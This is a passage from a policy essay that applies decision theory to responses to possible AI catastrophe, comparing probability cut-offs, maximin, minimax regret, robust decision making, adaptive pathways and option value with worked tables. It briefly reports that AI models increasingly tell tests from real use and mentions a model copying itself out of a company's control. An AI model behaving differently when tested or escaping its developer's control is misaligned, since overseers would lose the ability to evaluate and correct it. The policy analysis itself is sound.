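4. If the rescuer gambles, the possible totals are the same, except that 101 replaces 100.

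So the gamble is better once the planet is included. The rescuer can't affect the planet, so it presumably shouldn't influence the decision, and the gamble must be better without it too. The same argument applies to a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a billion and one people. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must accept either that distant, unalterable events affect what the rescuer should do, or that replacing an outcome with a better one might not improve a gamble.

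But fanaticism also leads to strange behaviour. Suppose a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with each toss. Every possible prize is finite, but the average is infinite, so a fanatic prefers a ticket for this game to any finite prize. Kosonen describes a fanatic who holds a ticket for a slightly better version. Whatever finite prize that ticket brings, the fanatic will then pay $100 to swap the prize for a new ticket to the ordinary game. Foreseeing this, the fanatic pays $50 in advance to rule out the swap, even though simply declining it later would be free.

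Fanatics must also prefer a chance of an infinite prize to any finite prize, however small the chance. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that, in practice, they would have to devote all their efforts to pursuing tiny differences in the probability of infinite value. Kosonen judges the debate inconclusive, which seems right. A government would do better to find out whether its decision depends on the answer than to try to settle the debate.

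### Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off

The simplest response is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Bradley Monton (2019) defends this in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, partly on the grounds that people live only once and can't repeat a long-shot gamble often enough to expect a win. Wilkinson replies that moral decisions are different, because so many people make them that the results average out across the world. That reply is less convincing for human extinction, since everyone's decisions then affect the same outcome.

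There is no agreed probability below which a risk can be ignored, and *Thresholds for Pascal's mugging* notes that the question has received little discussion. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, while Monton suggests roughly 1 in 2 quadrillion. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million could ignore it under Buffon's threshold but not under Monton's.

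A worse problem, which Barrington (2022) raises in *Deontological decision theory*, is that the result depends on how people divide up the possibilities. Suppose an AI catastrophe has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and an analyst splits it into 10,000 equally likely scenarios. Each has a probability of 1 in 10 million, so a cut-off of one in a million would remove them all. Seat belts raise the same issue. Wearing one makes almost no difference on a single journey, but *Some thoughts on fanaticism* justifies it by the overall risk that the habit reduces.

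Beckstead and Thomas consider a repair that ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends. This avoids the splitting problem but makes the cut-off absurdly important. Creating one good life with a probability just above the cut-off would be at least as good as creating 10^80 good lives with a probability just below it. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the cut-off leads either to verdicts much like the fanatic's or to circular preferences.

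Kosonen objects that people who discount small probabilities can also lose money through a foreseeable series of trades. Suppose the cut-off is 1 in a million, and a catastrophe with a probability of 1 in 2 million can happen only after a warning event that has a 10% chance of occurring. An official who ignores the risk today would sell the emergency equipment for a dollar. If the warning comes, the risk rises to 1 in 200,000, and the same official would pay far more to buy it back. A tiered framework with a cut-off could make this mistake, because its lower levels exist to prepare for warnings that may never come.

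A busy agency can still reasonably use a cut-off to decide what to read first, as long as the cut-off applies to the total risk.

### Limiting how much an outcome can count

Another way out is *bounded utility*, which limits how good or bad an outcome can be. The mugger can then no longer make up for a tiny probability by raising the stakes indefinitely. If the worst possible outcome counts as a loss of 1,000 units, a one-in-a-billion chance of it is an expected loss of a millionth of a unit. Kosonen notes that the standard axioms for maximising expected utility typically require such a bound.

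The trouble starts near the bound, where further gains or losses hardly count. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a coin toss. If it lands heads, option A gives 10 billion years of happy life and option B gives 10^80. If it lands tails, A brings an hour of misery and B an hour and one second. If 10 billion years is close enough to the ceiling, A is better, because the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra years of happy life. How close the world is to the ceiling may also depend on how many good lives there have been in remote galaxies, which brings back the problem of the distant planet. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of a floor, since an additional year of suffering doesn't seem less bad just because there has already been a lot of it.

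A more modest option for governments is to count only the people alive today, as Jones's main calculation does and as Shulman and Thornley recommend for public policy. Each life keeps its full value, but the loss is limited to about eight billion lives. Someone who cares equally about all future generations will find this unsatisfying, but it prevents anyone from winning an argument by assuming a larger number of future people.

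### Judging by the worst case

*Maximin* is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. It is one way to make the *precautionary principle* exact. Most versions of that principle say roughly that uncertainty about a serious harm is no excuse for failing to take precautions.

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. It avoids experts' wide disagreement about probabilities by not using them, but this makes the problem of very small probabilities worse, because a catastrophe counts fully however improbable it is. Humanity could also die out whether or not AI development is halted. During a halt, for example, the cause could be a secret military AI project or a pandemic that better AI would have stopped. If the worst cases are equally bad, maximin gives no reason to prefer either option.

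The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006), in *A Core Precautionary Principle*, therefore restricts the rule to cases that meet four conditions. The first three come from John Rawls:

- Decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
- They care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes they could not accept.
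- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Watching and preparing fit these conditions quite well because they give up almost nothing. A halt fits the second condition less well, because patients who might live to see a cure care a great deal about what they would lose, and Bostrom's case for haste depends on such patients. The fourth condition excludes Pascal's mugging, but someone has to decide which catastrophes are realistic, which requires a rough judgement of probability.

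In *Maximin*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2020) argues that the maximin rule is usually bad for regulation but allows exceptions. Some worst cases are likely enough, or terrible enough, that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would also support eliminating them. The rule may also make sense if extreme outcomes are unusually probable or if nobody can assign probabilities at all, though in these two situations Sunstein is more hesitant when precautions are very expensive or would sacrifice very large gains. AI could plausibly bring worst cases, but also what Sunstein calls "miracles", the extremely good outcomes that new technology can produce.

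### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Philosophers invented the muggers and devils, but a related problem arises in the economics of climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman presented the *dismal theorem*, a proof that the expected loss can be unlimited even if worse disasters are steadily less probable.

As people get poorer, each further loss hurts them more. Whether the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is finite therefore depends on how fast the probability of larger losses falls compared with how fast the value of a unit rises. With a risk aversion of 2, one unit is worth four times as much to somebody who has half as much to live on. If each successive halving of consumption is a tenth as likely as the one before, it adds 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4 times as much to the total, and the sum levels off at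 about 1.7 times the first term. But if each halving is a quarter as likely, every contribution is the same size and the sum grows without limit.

A distribution whose extreme outcomes become unlikely this slowly has a *fat tail*. Weitzman argued that fat tails arise when people estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data. They can't rule out that the true spread is much wider than it looks, so they must give extremes a higher probability. In the theorem, society would then give up an unlimited amount today to secure a little more consumption in the future.

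William Nordhaus (2011) replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the harm to people grows without limit as their consumption approaches zero. If the possible loss has a finite limit, the expected loss is also finite.

The break-even calculations for AI meet Nordhaus's condition because they put a finite value on extinction, which keeps the expected loss finite. Weitzman's warning still partly applies, because their results can depend mostly on what the analyst assumed about the very worst outcomes, for which there is hardly any evidence.

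### The chance that the argument is wrong

Extremely low estimates also have a weakness of their own. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg point out that a calculated probability is only as reliable as the argument behind it. The full probability of a disaster is

(chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed).

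One of their examples is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. Suppose a safety argument puts that risk at one in a billion, but one in a thousand such arguments has a serious flaw, and the risk would be one in a thousand if this one did. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the argument's own estimate. Making the calculation more precise wouldn't help, because almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

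Now take a forecaster who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million because physical bottlenecks seem to rule it out. If this person is 95% confident in that reasoning, and would otherwise put the chance at 1%, the total is

95% × 0.0001% + 5% × 1% ≈ 0.05%,

or about 500 times the original estimate. Allowing a 5% chance of error is hardly excessive, given how badly the 2022 tournament's forecasters underestimated AI progress. The seven participants who answered exactly zero would have needed an argument that could not possibly be wrong.

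The 1% is itself a judgement, and a smaller figure would lower the total. The correction doesn't help the mugger much, because Pascal should still think magic wildly improbable even if he has made some mistake. The correction can also lower an estimate close to 100%, since arguments for doom have flaws too.

### Which levels need fanatical reasoning

The table shows how large a loss, in years of world output, a catastrophe would have to cause for each level of the four-level example to break even. The illustrative costs, including forgone benefits, and the shares of risk removed are the same as before. For comparison, the deaths of everyone now alive would count as a loss of about 180 years of world output at Jones's value of life.

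| Level | Probability of one in a million | 0.05% | 0.38% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 1,000 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Prepare | 20,000 | 40 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Restrict | 1.4 million | 2,800 | 370 | 28 |
| Halt | 3.4 million | 6,900 | 900 | 69 |

Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5% can support any of the four levels without fanaticism. Even for the halt, the break-even point is 69 years, well below 180, counting only people alive today. People can still reject the halt because they expect it to remove less of the risk or to cost more, but that is an ordinary policy disagreement.

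At 0.38%, the median superforecaster's estimate in 2022, only the top two levels of response, restrictions and a halt, are in doubt. Restrictions are justified only if we count roughly one future generation as well as the present one, and a halt only if we count about four. Counting future generations this way is a contested moral view, but it is far from Pascal's mugging.

The problem does arise at a probability of one in a million. Watching would then be worthwhile for someone who counts four or five future generations, but preparing would require counting about 110 generations, and a halt almost 19,000. A forecaster who raises the estimate to 0.05% to allow for mistakes can justify the two lower levels by counting only people alive today, but the upper two still depend on counting very large numbers of future people.

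A small *change* in probability is different from a small probability. One official or one budget might lower the risk by only one part in a million, but the effort could still be worthwhile. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares this kind of work to voting in an election, where a single vote almost never decides the result, yet hardly anyone considers voting a case of Pascal's mugging.

The one-in-a-million case for a halt assumes that the halt removes 30% of the risk, a reduction of three in ten million. But a halt could also cause the catastrophe, perhaps by leading researchers to work in secret. If the chance of that is even one in a million, the halt adds more risk than it removes. Nobody can estimate probabilities that finely, so at this scale the size of the possible loss could be used to argue either for or against a halt.

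## Choosing a response without an agreed probability

A government can use the break-even rule only if it has a probability to put into it. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe differ so widely that the rule can support anything from doing nothing to a halt, depending on the estimate used. Decision theorists and planners have developed several ways to choose without agreeing on a probability. These methods can lead to different choices, and most still depend on judgements about probability at some point.

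### Risk and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they can't. A home insurer faces risk in this sense, because it knows roughly how many houses burn down each year. Nobody has a comparable record of intelligence explosions.

People treat known and unknown probabilities differently even when the stakes are small. Econport, a website on experimental economics, describes an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Someone draws one ball, and a correct bet pays $100. Most people would rather bet on red than on black. But if they can bet on two colours at once, most prefer black or yellow to red or yellow. The first choice makes sense only if black is less likely than red, and the second only if black is more likely, so no probability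 for black fits both. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, concluded that such people are not acting on any probabilities, although their behaviour is "deliberate and orderly".

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the research organisation RAND, calls it *deep uncertainty* when analysts do not know, or the parties cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. AI policy has all three problems, because researchers disagree about whether the feedback loop sustains itself, how likely a catastrophe is, and how much future generations count.

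### Keeping a range of probabilities

A government could keep every estimate it considers reasonable instead of choosing one. The table shows the average total cost, in years of world output, of each level in the four-level example at three probabilities of catastrophe. It uses the same illustrative inputs as before, including forgone benefits. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

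| Level | 0.4% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 0.079 | 1.98 | 9.90 |
| Prepare | 0.076 | 1.88 | 9.40 |
| Restrict | 0.27 | 1.79 | 8.11 |
| Halt | 1.28 | 2.22 | 6.14 |

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for such cases in 1989. For each option, the government finds the probability in the range that gives the worst average result, then chooses the option whose worst average is least bad. This is maximin again, applied to averages instead of single outcomes. If the range runs from 0.4% to 10%, the government would choose "restrict", whose worst average is 1.79. If it also takes a 50% estimate seriously, it would choose a halt.

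So a single pessimistic forecaster can decide the outcome, however many optimists disagree. People then end up arguing about whose estimates belong in the range instead of about the probabilities.

A more cautious rule, *maximality*, avoids this. Under this rule, as described in the forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, you prefer A to B only if A does better under every probability in your set. At every probability between 0.4% and 10%, preparing does better than watching alone and better than a halt. Neither preparing nor restricting is better across the whole range, so the rule permits both. It excludes watching alone as too little and a halt as too much, but it doesn't help a government decide whether to impose restrictions.

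*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares six rules of this kind and shows with a simple numerical example that they can lead to different choices. Acknowledging uncertainty about a probability therefore doesn't determine which response to choose.

New evidence may not settle it either. The standard method, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, is to update each probability in the set separately. Suppose everyone agrees that some warning sign is five times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. If the sign appears, the range of 0.4% to 10% becomes about 2% to 36%. Everyone is more worried, but the gap between the lowest and highest estimates has grown from about 10 percentage points to 34, and a halt is now among the permitted options.

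### Minimax regret

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed comparing options by *regret*, the difference between what an option costs and what the best option would have cost in the same circumstances. The steps are:

1. List the possible futures and work out the cost of every option in each.
2. In each future, subtract the lowest cost from all the others.
3. Find the largest regret for each option, and choose the option for which it is smallest.

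The next table applies this to the four levels. If no transition comes, a measure has a cost but no benefit. Without any measures, the chance of catastrophe is 5% in a slow transition and 25% in a fast one. A catastrophe again means losing 20 years of output. Each cell gives the total cost, with the regret in brackets.

| Level | No transition | Slow transition | Fast transition | Largest regret |
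|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.99 (0.05) | 4.95 (1.26) | 1.26 |
| Prepare | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.94 (0.00) | 4.70 (1.01) | 1.01 |
| Restrict | 0.21 (0.21) | 1.00 (0.06) | 4.16 (0.47) | 0.47 |
| Halt | 1.24 (1.24) | 1.73 (0.79) | 3.69 (0.00) | 1.24 |

Minimax regret selects "restrict", which is not the best option in any of the three futures but is never very far from the best. Maximin would lead to a halt, because it compares the options only in the fast transition, where every option does worst. Minimax regret also takes into account what a halt would waste if no transition came.

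The result is sensitive to the inputs, though. A halt loses 1.24 years here, including one year of forgone benefits. If the forgone benefits were only half a year, the largest regret for a halt would fall to 0.74. The largest regret for restrictions would rise to 0.97, because a halt would now be a much better choice in a fast transition. The rule would then select a halt.

The rule's choice can also change when a seemingly irrelevant option is added, one that the rule itself rejects. Suppose the original costs apply and the government has a fifth option, a longer halt that costs two years of output in total and removes 90% of the risk. Its largest regret is 2.0, so the rule rejects it. But it does so well in a fast transition that the largest regret for restrictions rises to 1.66, while the figure for the ordinary halt stays at 1.24. The rule therefore selects the ordinary halt instead of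 restrictions.

Using the table requires no probability for the transition, but it does require one for catastrophe once a transition happens. Somebody also has to decide which futures to include as columns, and the rule can't settle that choice. A sceptic who considers a fast transition absurd will want to delete that column, and the rule would then select "prepare".

### Looking for the conditions under which a plan fails

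*Robust decision making*, which Lempert, Popper and Bankes helped to develop, begins with a plan and searches for the futures in which it goes wrong. The aim is a plan that does reasonably well across many futures, even if it is not the best in any of them. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe four steps:

1. The people affected agree on their goals, the available options and the main uncertainties.
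2. Analysts run a computer model of the plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
3. They look for what the failures have in common.
4. They compare ways of fixing those failures, including what each would cost, and repeat the process with a better plan.

RAND did this for a water agency in Southern California whose 2005 plan had ignored climate change. In 120 of 200 simulated futures, the plan cost at least 20% more than the agency had expected. Nearly all of these failures combined at least 10% less rain, at least 3% less of it soaking into the ground, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than expected, though any one of these alone was manageable.

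The agency then considered keeping the same early investments but checking every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, and acting if the gap passed a set threshold. This cut the number of failures to about 30. Some extra recycling and water storage cut it to 25, and the agency chose that version. Lempert and colleagues say that it won support even from people who were dubious about climate change. That is encouraging for anyone who needs sceptics and believers to agree on AI policy.

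A cruder version of the search is possible for AI. In the four-level example, restrictions add 0.21 years to the cost and a catastrophe costs 20 years, so restrictions fail unless

probability of catastrophe × share of the risk removed > 0.21 ÷ 20 ≈ 1%.

If the probability is below 1%, a restriction isn't justified even if it removes all of the risk. At 2%, it must remove about half of the risk, and at 5%, about a fifth. Officials who disagree over whether the probability is 2% or 5% might learn more by studying how well caps on AI development would work. The case for preparing holds under much weaker assumptions. At a probability of 0.4%, preparing is worthwhile even if it removes little more than 1% of the risk.

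This method has weaknesses too. The analysts chose which futures to simulate, so failing in 25 of 200 does not mean a 12.5% chance of failure. The water agency also had a model of rainfall and pipes that all sides could more or less accept, and nobody has an equally trusted model of an AI transition. The method can also still require probabilities at the end. *Adapt or Perish*, a review of planning methods, describes a version whose last step is to plot how each policy performs against the probability of the scenarios in which it fails. Someone still has to judge whether those scenarios are likely enough to worry about, but by then they know which ones matter.

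### Adaptive pathways and the Thames

The water agency's five-yearly check made a big difference, and some planners build the whole plan around such checks. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, treat a plan as a sequence of measures, each with a *tipping point*, the conditions under which it no longer meets its goal. The date when those conditions arrive, the measure's "sell-by date", depends on how the future turns out. Planners track *signposts*, which are equivalent to the indicators in a tiered framework, and act when one reaches a trigger value. They draw the possible sequences like a metro map, with stations where they can switch from one sequence to another.

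London's flood defences are a well-documented case. When the planners began, they did not know how fast the sea would rise. Their scenarios for extreme water levels in 2100 ran from 90 centimetres above the present to 2.7 metres. *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) lists the thresholds they chose:

- The Thames Barrier, a set of movable gates across the river, can close about 50 times a year on average. More closures would leave too little time for maintenance. Before that point, the walls upstream must be half a metre higher, so that the barrier can stay open for more of the high tides.
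- Downstream walls must be higher before the level of a one-in-a-thousand-year flood passes 5.24 metres at Southend, on the coast.
- A new or improved barrier must be ready before that flood level reaches 6.5 metres at the barrier itself.

The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* gives seven options for that last step. The agency will choose by 2040, because the new defences must be working by 2070 and take decades to design and build. Until then it needs rights to enough land for all seven. If the sea rises faster than expected, the deadlines come sooner but the required heights stay the same. An update in 2023 brought the deadline for the upstream walls forward by 15 years, to 2050. People who disagree about how fast the sea will rise can therefore support the same plan and differ only on when its steps are due.

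A tiered response framework has the same parts.

| Part | Thames | Four-level AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Barrier closures per year | Speed of AI progress relative to its past rate |
| Trigger | An average of 50 | A reading of three for six months |
| Measure | Raise the upstream walls | Cap how fast capabilities may rise |
| Kept ready in advance | Land for every barrier option | Staff, emergency plans and means of verification |

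The comparison breaks down over speed. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* promises a review every five years and a new plan every ten, which is fine for a river. Suppose instead that the extra speed of AI progress (the reading minus one) doubles every five months, the rate that Kokotajlo estimates for AI's help with coding. If a law takes two years to pass and must be in force when the reading hits three, legislators have to begin 4.8 doublings earlier. The extra speed is then

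2 ÷ 2^4.8 ≈ 0.07,

so the indicator reads 1.07, which nobody could distinguish from normal progress. Measures that take this long can't wait for a trigger and belong in the preparations.

There is also little proof that adaptive plans work better than others. Haasnoot and colleagues quote an earlier warning that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method, and that watching a single plan over time can't prove it either unless a competing plan runs alongside it. London can't run two plans for the Thames side by side, and its biggest decision is still more than a decade away.

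### What this reasoning recommends for AI

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse say that an intelligence explosion this century is more likely than not, though not certain. They argue for preparing anyway, because much of the preparation would waste little if it proved unnecessary, and because waiting for clear warning signs would leave it too late to prepare. One example is an *if-then commitment*, a promise to adopt certain safeguards if a test finds a dangerous capability. Until a test finds one, the commitment requires only designing and running the tests.

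Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, makes a similar case without assuming an intelligence explosion. Xavier argues that public governance "cannot depend on one forecast" and should remain usable whether AI progress slows, continues at its current rate or accelerates. The proposal includes triggers that automatically tighten controls, and reviews every three or six months. Xavier has not tested it empirically, and it could fail in all three scenarios if an agency lacks the staff to run it.

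Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, applies robust decision making to AI companies' own safety policies. These policies already contain triggers, but most are internal and address hazards separately. Mengesha finds no explicit trigger or response for a model that copies itself out of a company's control but then fails to improve itself. To fix this, Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies, cloud providers and governments would file their if-then plans in advance, perhaps with a bond that they would lose if they failed to act.

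Clear triggers may also help people cooperate. Mengesha cites experiments in which players must jointly contribute enough to avoid a disaster. When players are unsure how much is enough, cooperation collapses, even among those who want it to succeed. People who can't agree on the probability of a catastrophe can still tell one another what they would do if they saw certain evidence.

### Are some measures worthwhile under every forecast?

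The strictest test of this claim is to assume that no transition ever happens. The dollar figures below are converted from the illustrative costs in the four-level example, and the other entries are rough judgements.

| Measure | Cost if no transition comes | Other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on how far AI has automated AI research | About $1 billion, and some loss of company secrecy | Evidence for ordinary AI policy |
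| If-then commitments | Designing and running tests | Finding more ordinary dangers |
| Training civil servants to use advanced AI | Staff time and security checks | Better-informed government |
| Emergency plans and trained staff | Up to about $100 billion | Other AI emergencies, such as large cyberattacks |
| Tools for verifying an agreement | Development costs | Few, unless there is an agreement to verify |
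| Legal power to order a halt | Little money, but a danger of abuse | Few |
| Caps on AI development | Over $20 trillion, mostly in missed benefits | Possibly fewer ordinary AI accidents |

Training civil servants comes closest to passing this test. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that officials in sensitive posts often can't easily use the best publicly available models, and fixing that would be useful even if AI progress stopped tomorrow. Reporting rules and if-then commitments probably pass too, but Mengesha warns that monitoring of indicators dwindles to occasional check-ins without continued funding for data and analysts, and that false alarms damage the credibility of the whole system.

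A full programme of emergency preparation breaks even at a probability of 0.1%, so a lower forecast would justify it only if it had other uses. At a probability of 0.05%, those uses would have to cover half the cost. That seems possible for trained staff and tested plans, but much less plausible for verification tools. A smaller programme would be easier to justify.

Giving a government the legal power to order a halt costs almost no money, but the government could abuse that power even if no transition ever came. An expiry date would reduce this danger, but legislators would then have to renew the power in years when nothing alarming had happened.

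Some of MacAskill and Moorhouse's other suggestions depend on the forecast. They consider speeding up algorithmic progress now, so that less room for sudden improvement remains when an intelligence explosion begins. If they are right about the explosion, this could make it slower and easier to manage. But someone who thinks the feedback loop is just below the threshold for an explosion might fear that the policy would trigger one.

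The measures that nearly everyone can accept remove little of the risk directly. In the four-level example, watching and preparing together remove 6% of the risk, while restrictions and a halt would remove another 45%. Preparation can't replace those stronger measures, and the case for using them still depends heavily on the probability people assign.

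## Whether to act now or wait for better evidence

Waiting helps only if useful evidence is coming and governments can still act on it when it arrives. In that case, people who can't agree on a probability today might agree in a year. Waiting is most attractive before restrictions or a halt, because these are the most burdensome measures and the case for them depends most on the probability.

### What it is worth to keep a choice open

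*Option value* is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, developed the idea for decisions such as whether to clear a forest. A developer who leaves an ancient forest standing this year can still clear it next year, but clearing it can't be undone. If people may soon learn how valuable the forest is, preserving it for now has an extra value that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out.

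A company faces a similar choice when it considers publishing the weights of a powerful AI model, the numbers that anyone needs to run a copy. It can't take them back afterwards. Suppose that publishing brings a benefit of 10 in the first year. After that, there is a 60% chance that the model proves safe and brings another 100, and a 40% chance that criminals use it to do 120 of damage. Publishing now is worth

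10 + 60% × 100 − 40% × 120 = 22

on average, which is better than the zero from never publishing. But if a year of testing would reveal whether the model is safe, the company can wait and publish only if it is:

60% × 100 = 60.

Waiting is better by 38, even after losing the first year's benefit. It is worthwhile even with imperfect tests, as long as they would catch a dangerous model at least slightly more than one time in five.

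If the company would learn nothing from the tests, waiting would be worth only 12, and it should publish at once. It should also publish at once if it could withdraw the model after the first year, before any damage. Waiting therefore makes sense only if the outcome is uncertain, publishing can't be undone, and the company would learn something new in the meantime.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a guide for policy analysts, notes that few studies have measured this value in practice. One study of Costa Rican forests found that it justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. Anyone who uses option value to argue for delaying AI should be able to say what they expect to learn and when.

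### Irreversible steps on both sides

The OECD points out that climate policy involves two irreversible losses. Governments can't recover money spent on cutting emissions, and they can't reverse the warming that occurs if they wait. AI policy has the same problem, because people who lose control of advanced AI may never regain it, and a government that takes emergency powers to stop AI development may never give them up.

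Suppose that delaying a halt by a year adds two percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that destroys the equivalent of 20 years of world output. The expected loss from the delay is then 0.4 years of output. If imposing the halt now had a 10% chance of entrenching powers that do harm equal to four years of output, the expected loss would also be 0.4 years. With these numbers, the risk of irreversible harm gives no reason to prefer acting now or waiting.

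An expiry date or court review could make the powers easier to remove, which would strengthen the case for acting early. Governments can also take steps that keep both choices open. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that the stakes and the uncertainty justify building the capacity to govern AI now, whether one is optimistic or pessimistic about it. That is a good argument for the watch and prepare levels, but it doesn't establish when a government should use the powers it has prepared.

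### Learning by waiting or by using

In *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), Hanemann notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive over time whether or not anyone developed the land. For AI, the choice between acting now and waiting depends heavily on whether that assumption holds.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models industries that each choose between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new one might lead to a disaster, after which some industries would be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. Society should therefore adopt the new technology first in the industries where the damage would be smallest, and expand faster once it is fairly sure that the technology is safe. Private companies move too quickly because they bear only part of the damage.

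In their numerical example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half the industries using the technology can't switch back, and the damage is between one and five times an industry's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

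In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly because the damage is assumed to grow with the technology's capabilities, and because a short delay matters less when so much growth lies ahead. If the damage is smaller than the benefits of continued use, faster growth calls for faster adoption instead.

The long delays also reflect slow learning. By Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, one uneventful year lowers the estimated chance of a disaster from 20% to about 19%, and 20 such years lower it to about 8%. A short pause would teach people very little unless researchers used it to run informative tests. The model concerns the spread of AI through the economy, so slow adoption would not necessarily prevent an intelligence explosion inside one company.

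Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replaces the assumption about learning. People now discover harm only by using AI, and wider use makes them more likely to notice it. Suppose that using a system everywhere brings a benefit of 1 a year, with a 35% chance that it also causes 3 of harm. The average result for one year is

1 − 35% × 3 = −0.05,

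so a government that looked only one year ahead would refuse. The next table applies Gans's model to two years. If no harm appears in the first year, the government extends the system to everyone in the second. If harm does appear, the government stops using the system, or, if it can't, at least doesn't expand its use.

| Use in the first year | Average total if use is reversible | Average total if use is irreversible |
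|---|---|---|
| None, and none in the second year | 0 | 0 |
| 46% | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Everywhere | 0.60 | −0.10 |

This mildly pessimistic government should adopt the system everywhere if it can reverse the decision later, and run a large trial if it can't. An optimistic government facing an irreversible choice should slow down. Gans also considers "lab learning", in which researchers can find the harm without wider use. This removes the reason to hurry, and an optimistic government facing an irreversible choice still has reason to delay.

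Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as misinformation and lost jobs, which people could survive and study. No one could learn from human extinction afterward, so the argument for faster adoption doesn't extend to it. But according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Laboratory tests could therefore miss dangerous capabilities, which would make it less useful to wait a year for their results.

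*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning about a technology both by waiting and by using it. It considers a regulator that wants the best guaranteed result but doesn't know what the company has privately learned. In the paper's solution, the regulator caps how far the company may scale up its technology in each period and revises the cap as evidence comes in. No other policy offers a better guarantee, and among the policies that match it, this is the only one the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

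The proof assumes that the company can't undo steps it has taken, and that it gains more from success or suffers less from failure than society does. Such a company would normally want to go faster than is best for society, so if it stays below the cap, it has probably learned something that gives everyone a reason to be careful. The proof gives fairly strong theoretical support for adjustable caps at the "restrict" level, provided a regulator can measure the company's progress and enforce the cap.

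### How early a trigger has to fire

Even excellent evidence is useless if it arrives too late. A level of response can work only if

time left when the trigger fires > time to detect + time to decide + time to carry out.

Suppose a trigger fires when AI would be 24 months away from a dangerous capability at the old rate of progress. Officials need two months to confirm the reading, three to agree on restrictions and four to put them into force, which makes nine months in total.

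| Speed of progress | Time left | Result of a nine-month response | Months of old-rate progress needed as warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rate | 24 months | 15 months early | 9 |
| Twice as fast | 12 months | 3 months early | 18 |
| Four times as fast | 6 months | 3 months late | 36 |

These figures are based on a constant speed after the trigger fires. Suppose instead that progress starts at double speed and the extra speed then doubles every five months, as in the earlier example about legislation. The 24 months of progress then take a little over eight months, and the response that would have been three months early is slightly late.

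A government could set the trigger lower, but that would cause more false alarms. It could also shorten the delays. If legislators have already passed the law and inspectors already know what to do, deciding to act and carrying out the decision might take one month each. The whole response would then take four months, which is fast enough for progress at up to six times the old rate. In this example, preparation makes more difference than a better forecast would.

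Bengio and colleagues note that major laws usually take years, and a pilot study suggests that other parts of government would also be too slow. In that study, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) rated what governments could do in scenarios covering loss of control, concentration of power, and biological and cyber threats. In the vast majority of cases, a government would have to prepare in advance to use the necessary capability in time.

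Existing agencies could cope better with biological and cyber emergencies than with a loss of control over AI. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities assessed, with no substitute for any of them, so the response could fail if even one were missing. The exact results mean little, because the researchers assigned the ratings themselves and covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list. Still, governments probably couldn't improvise a response to an emergency they had never practised for.

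### The Collingridge and evidence dilemmas

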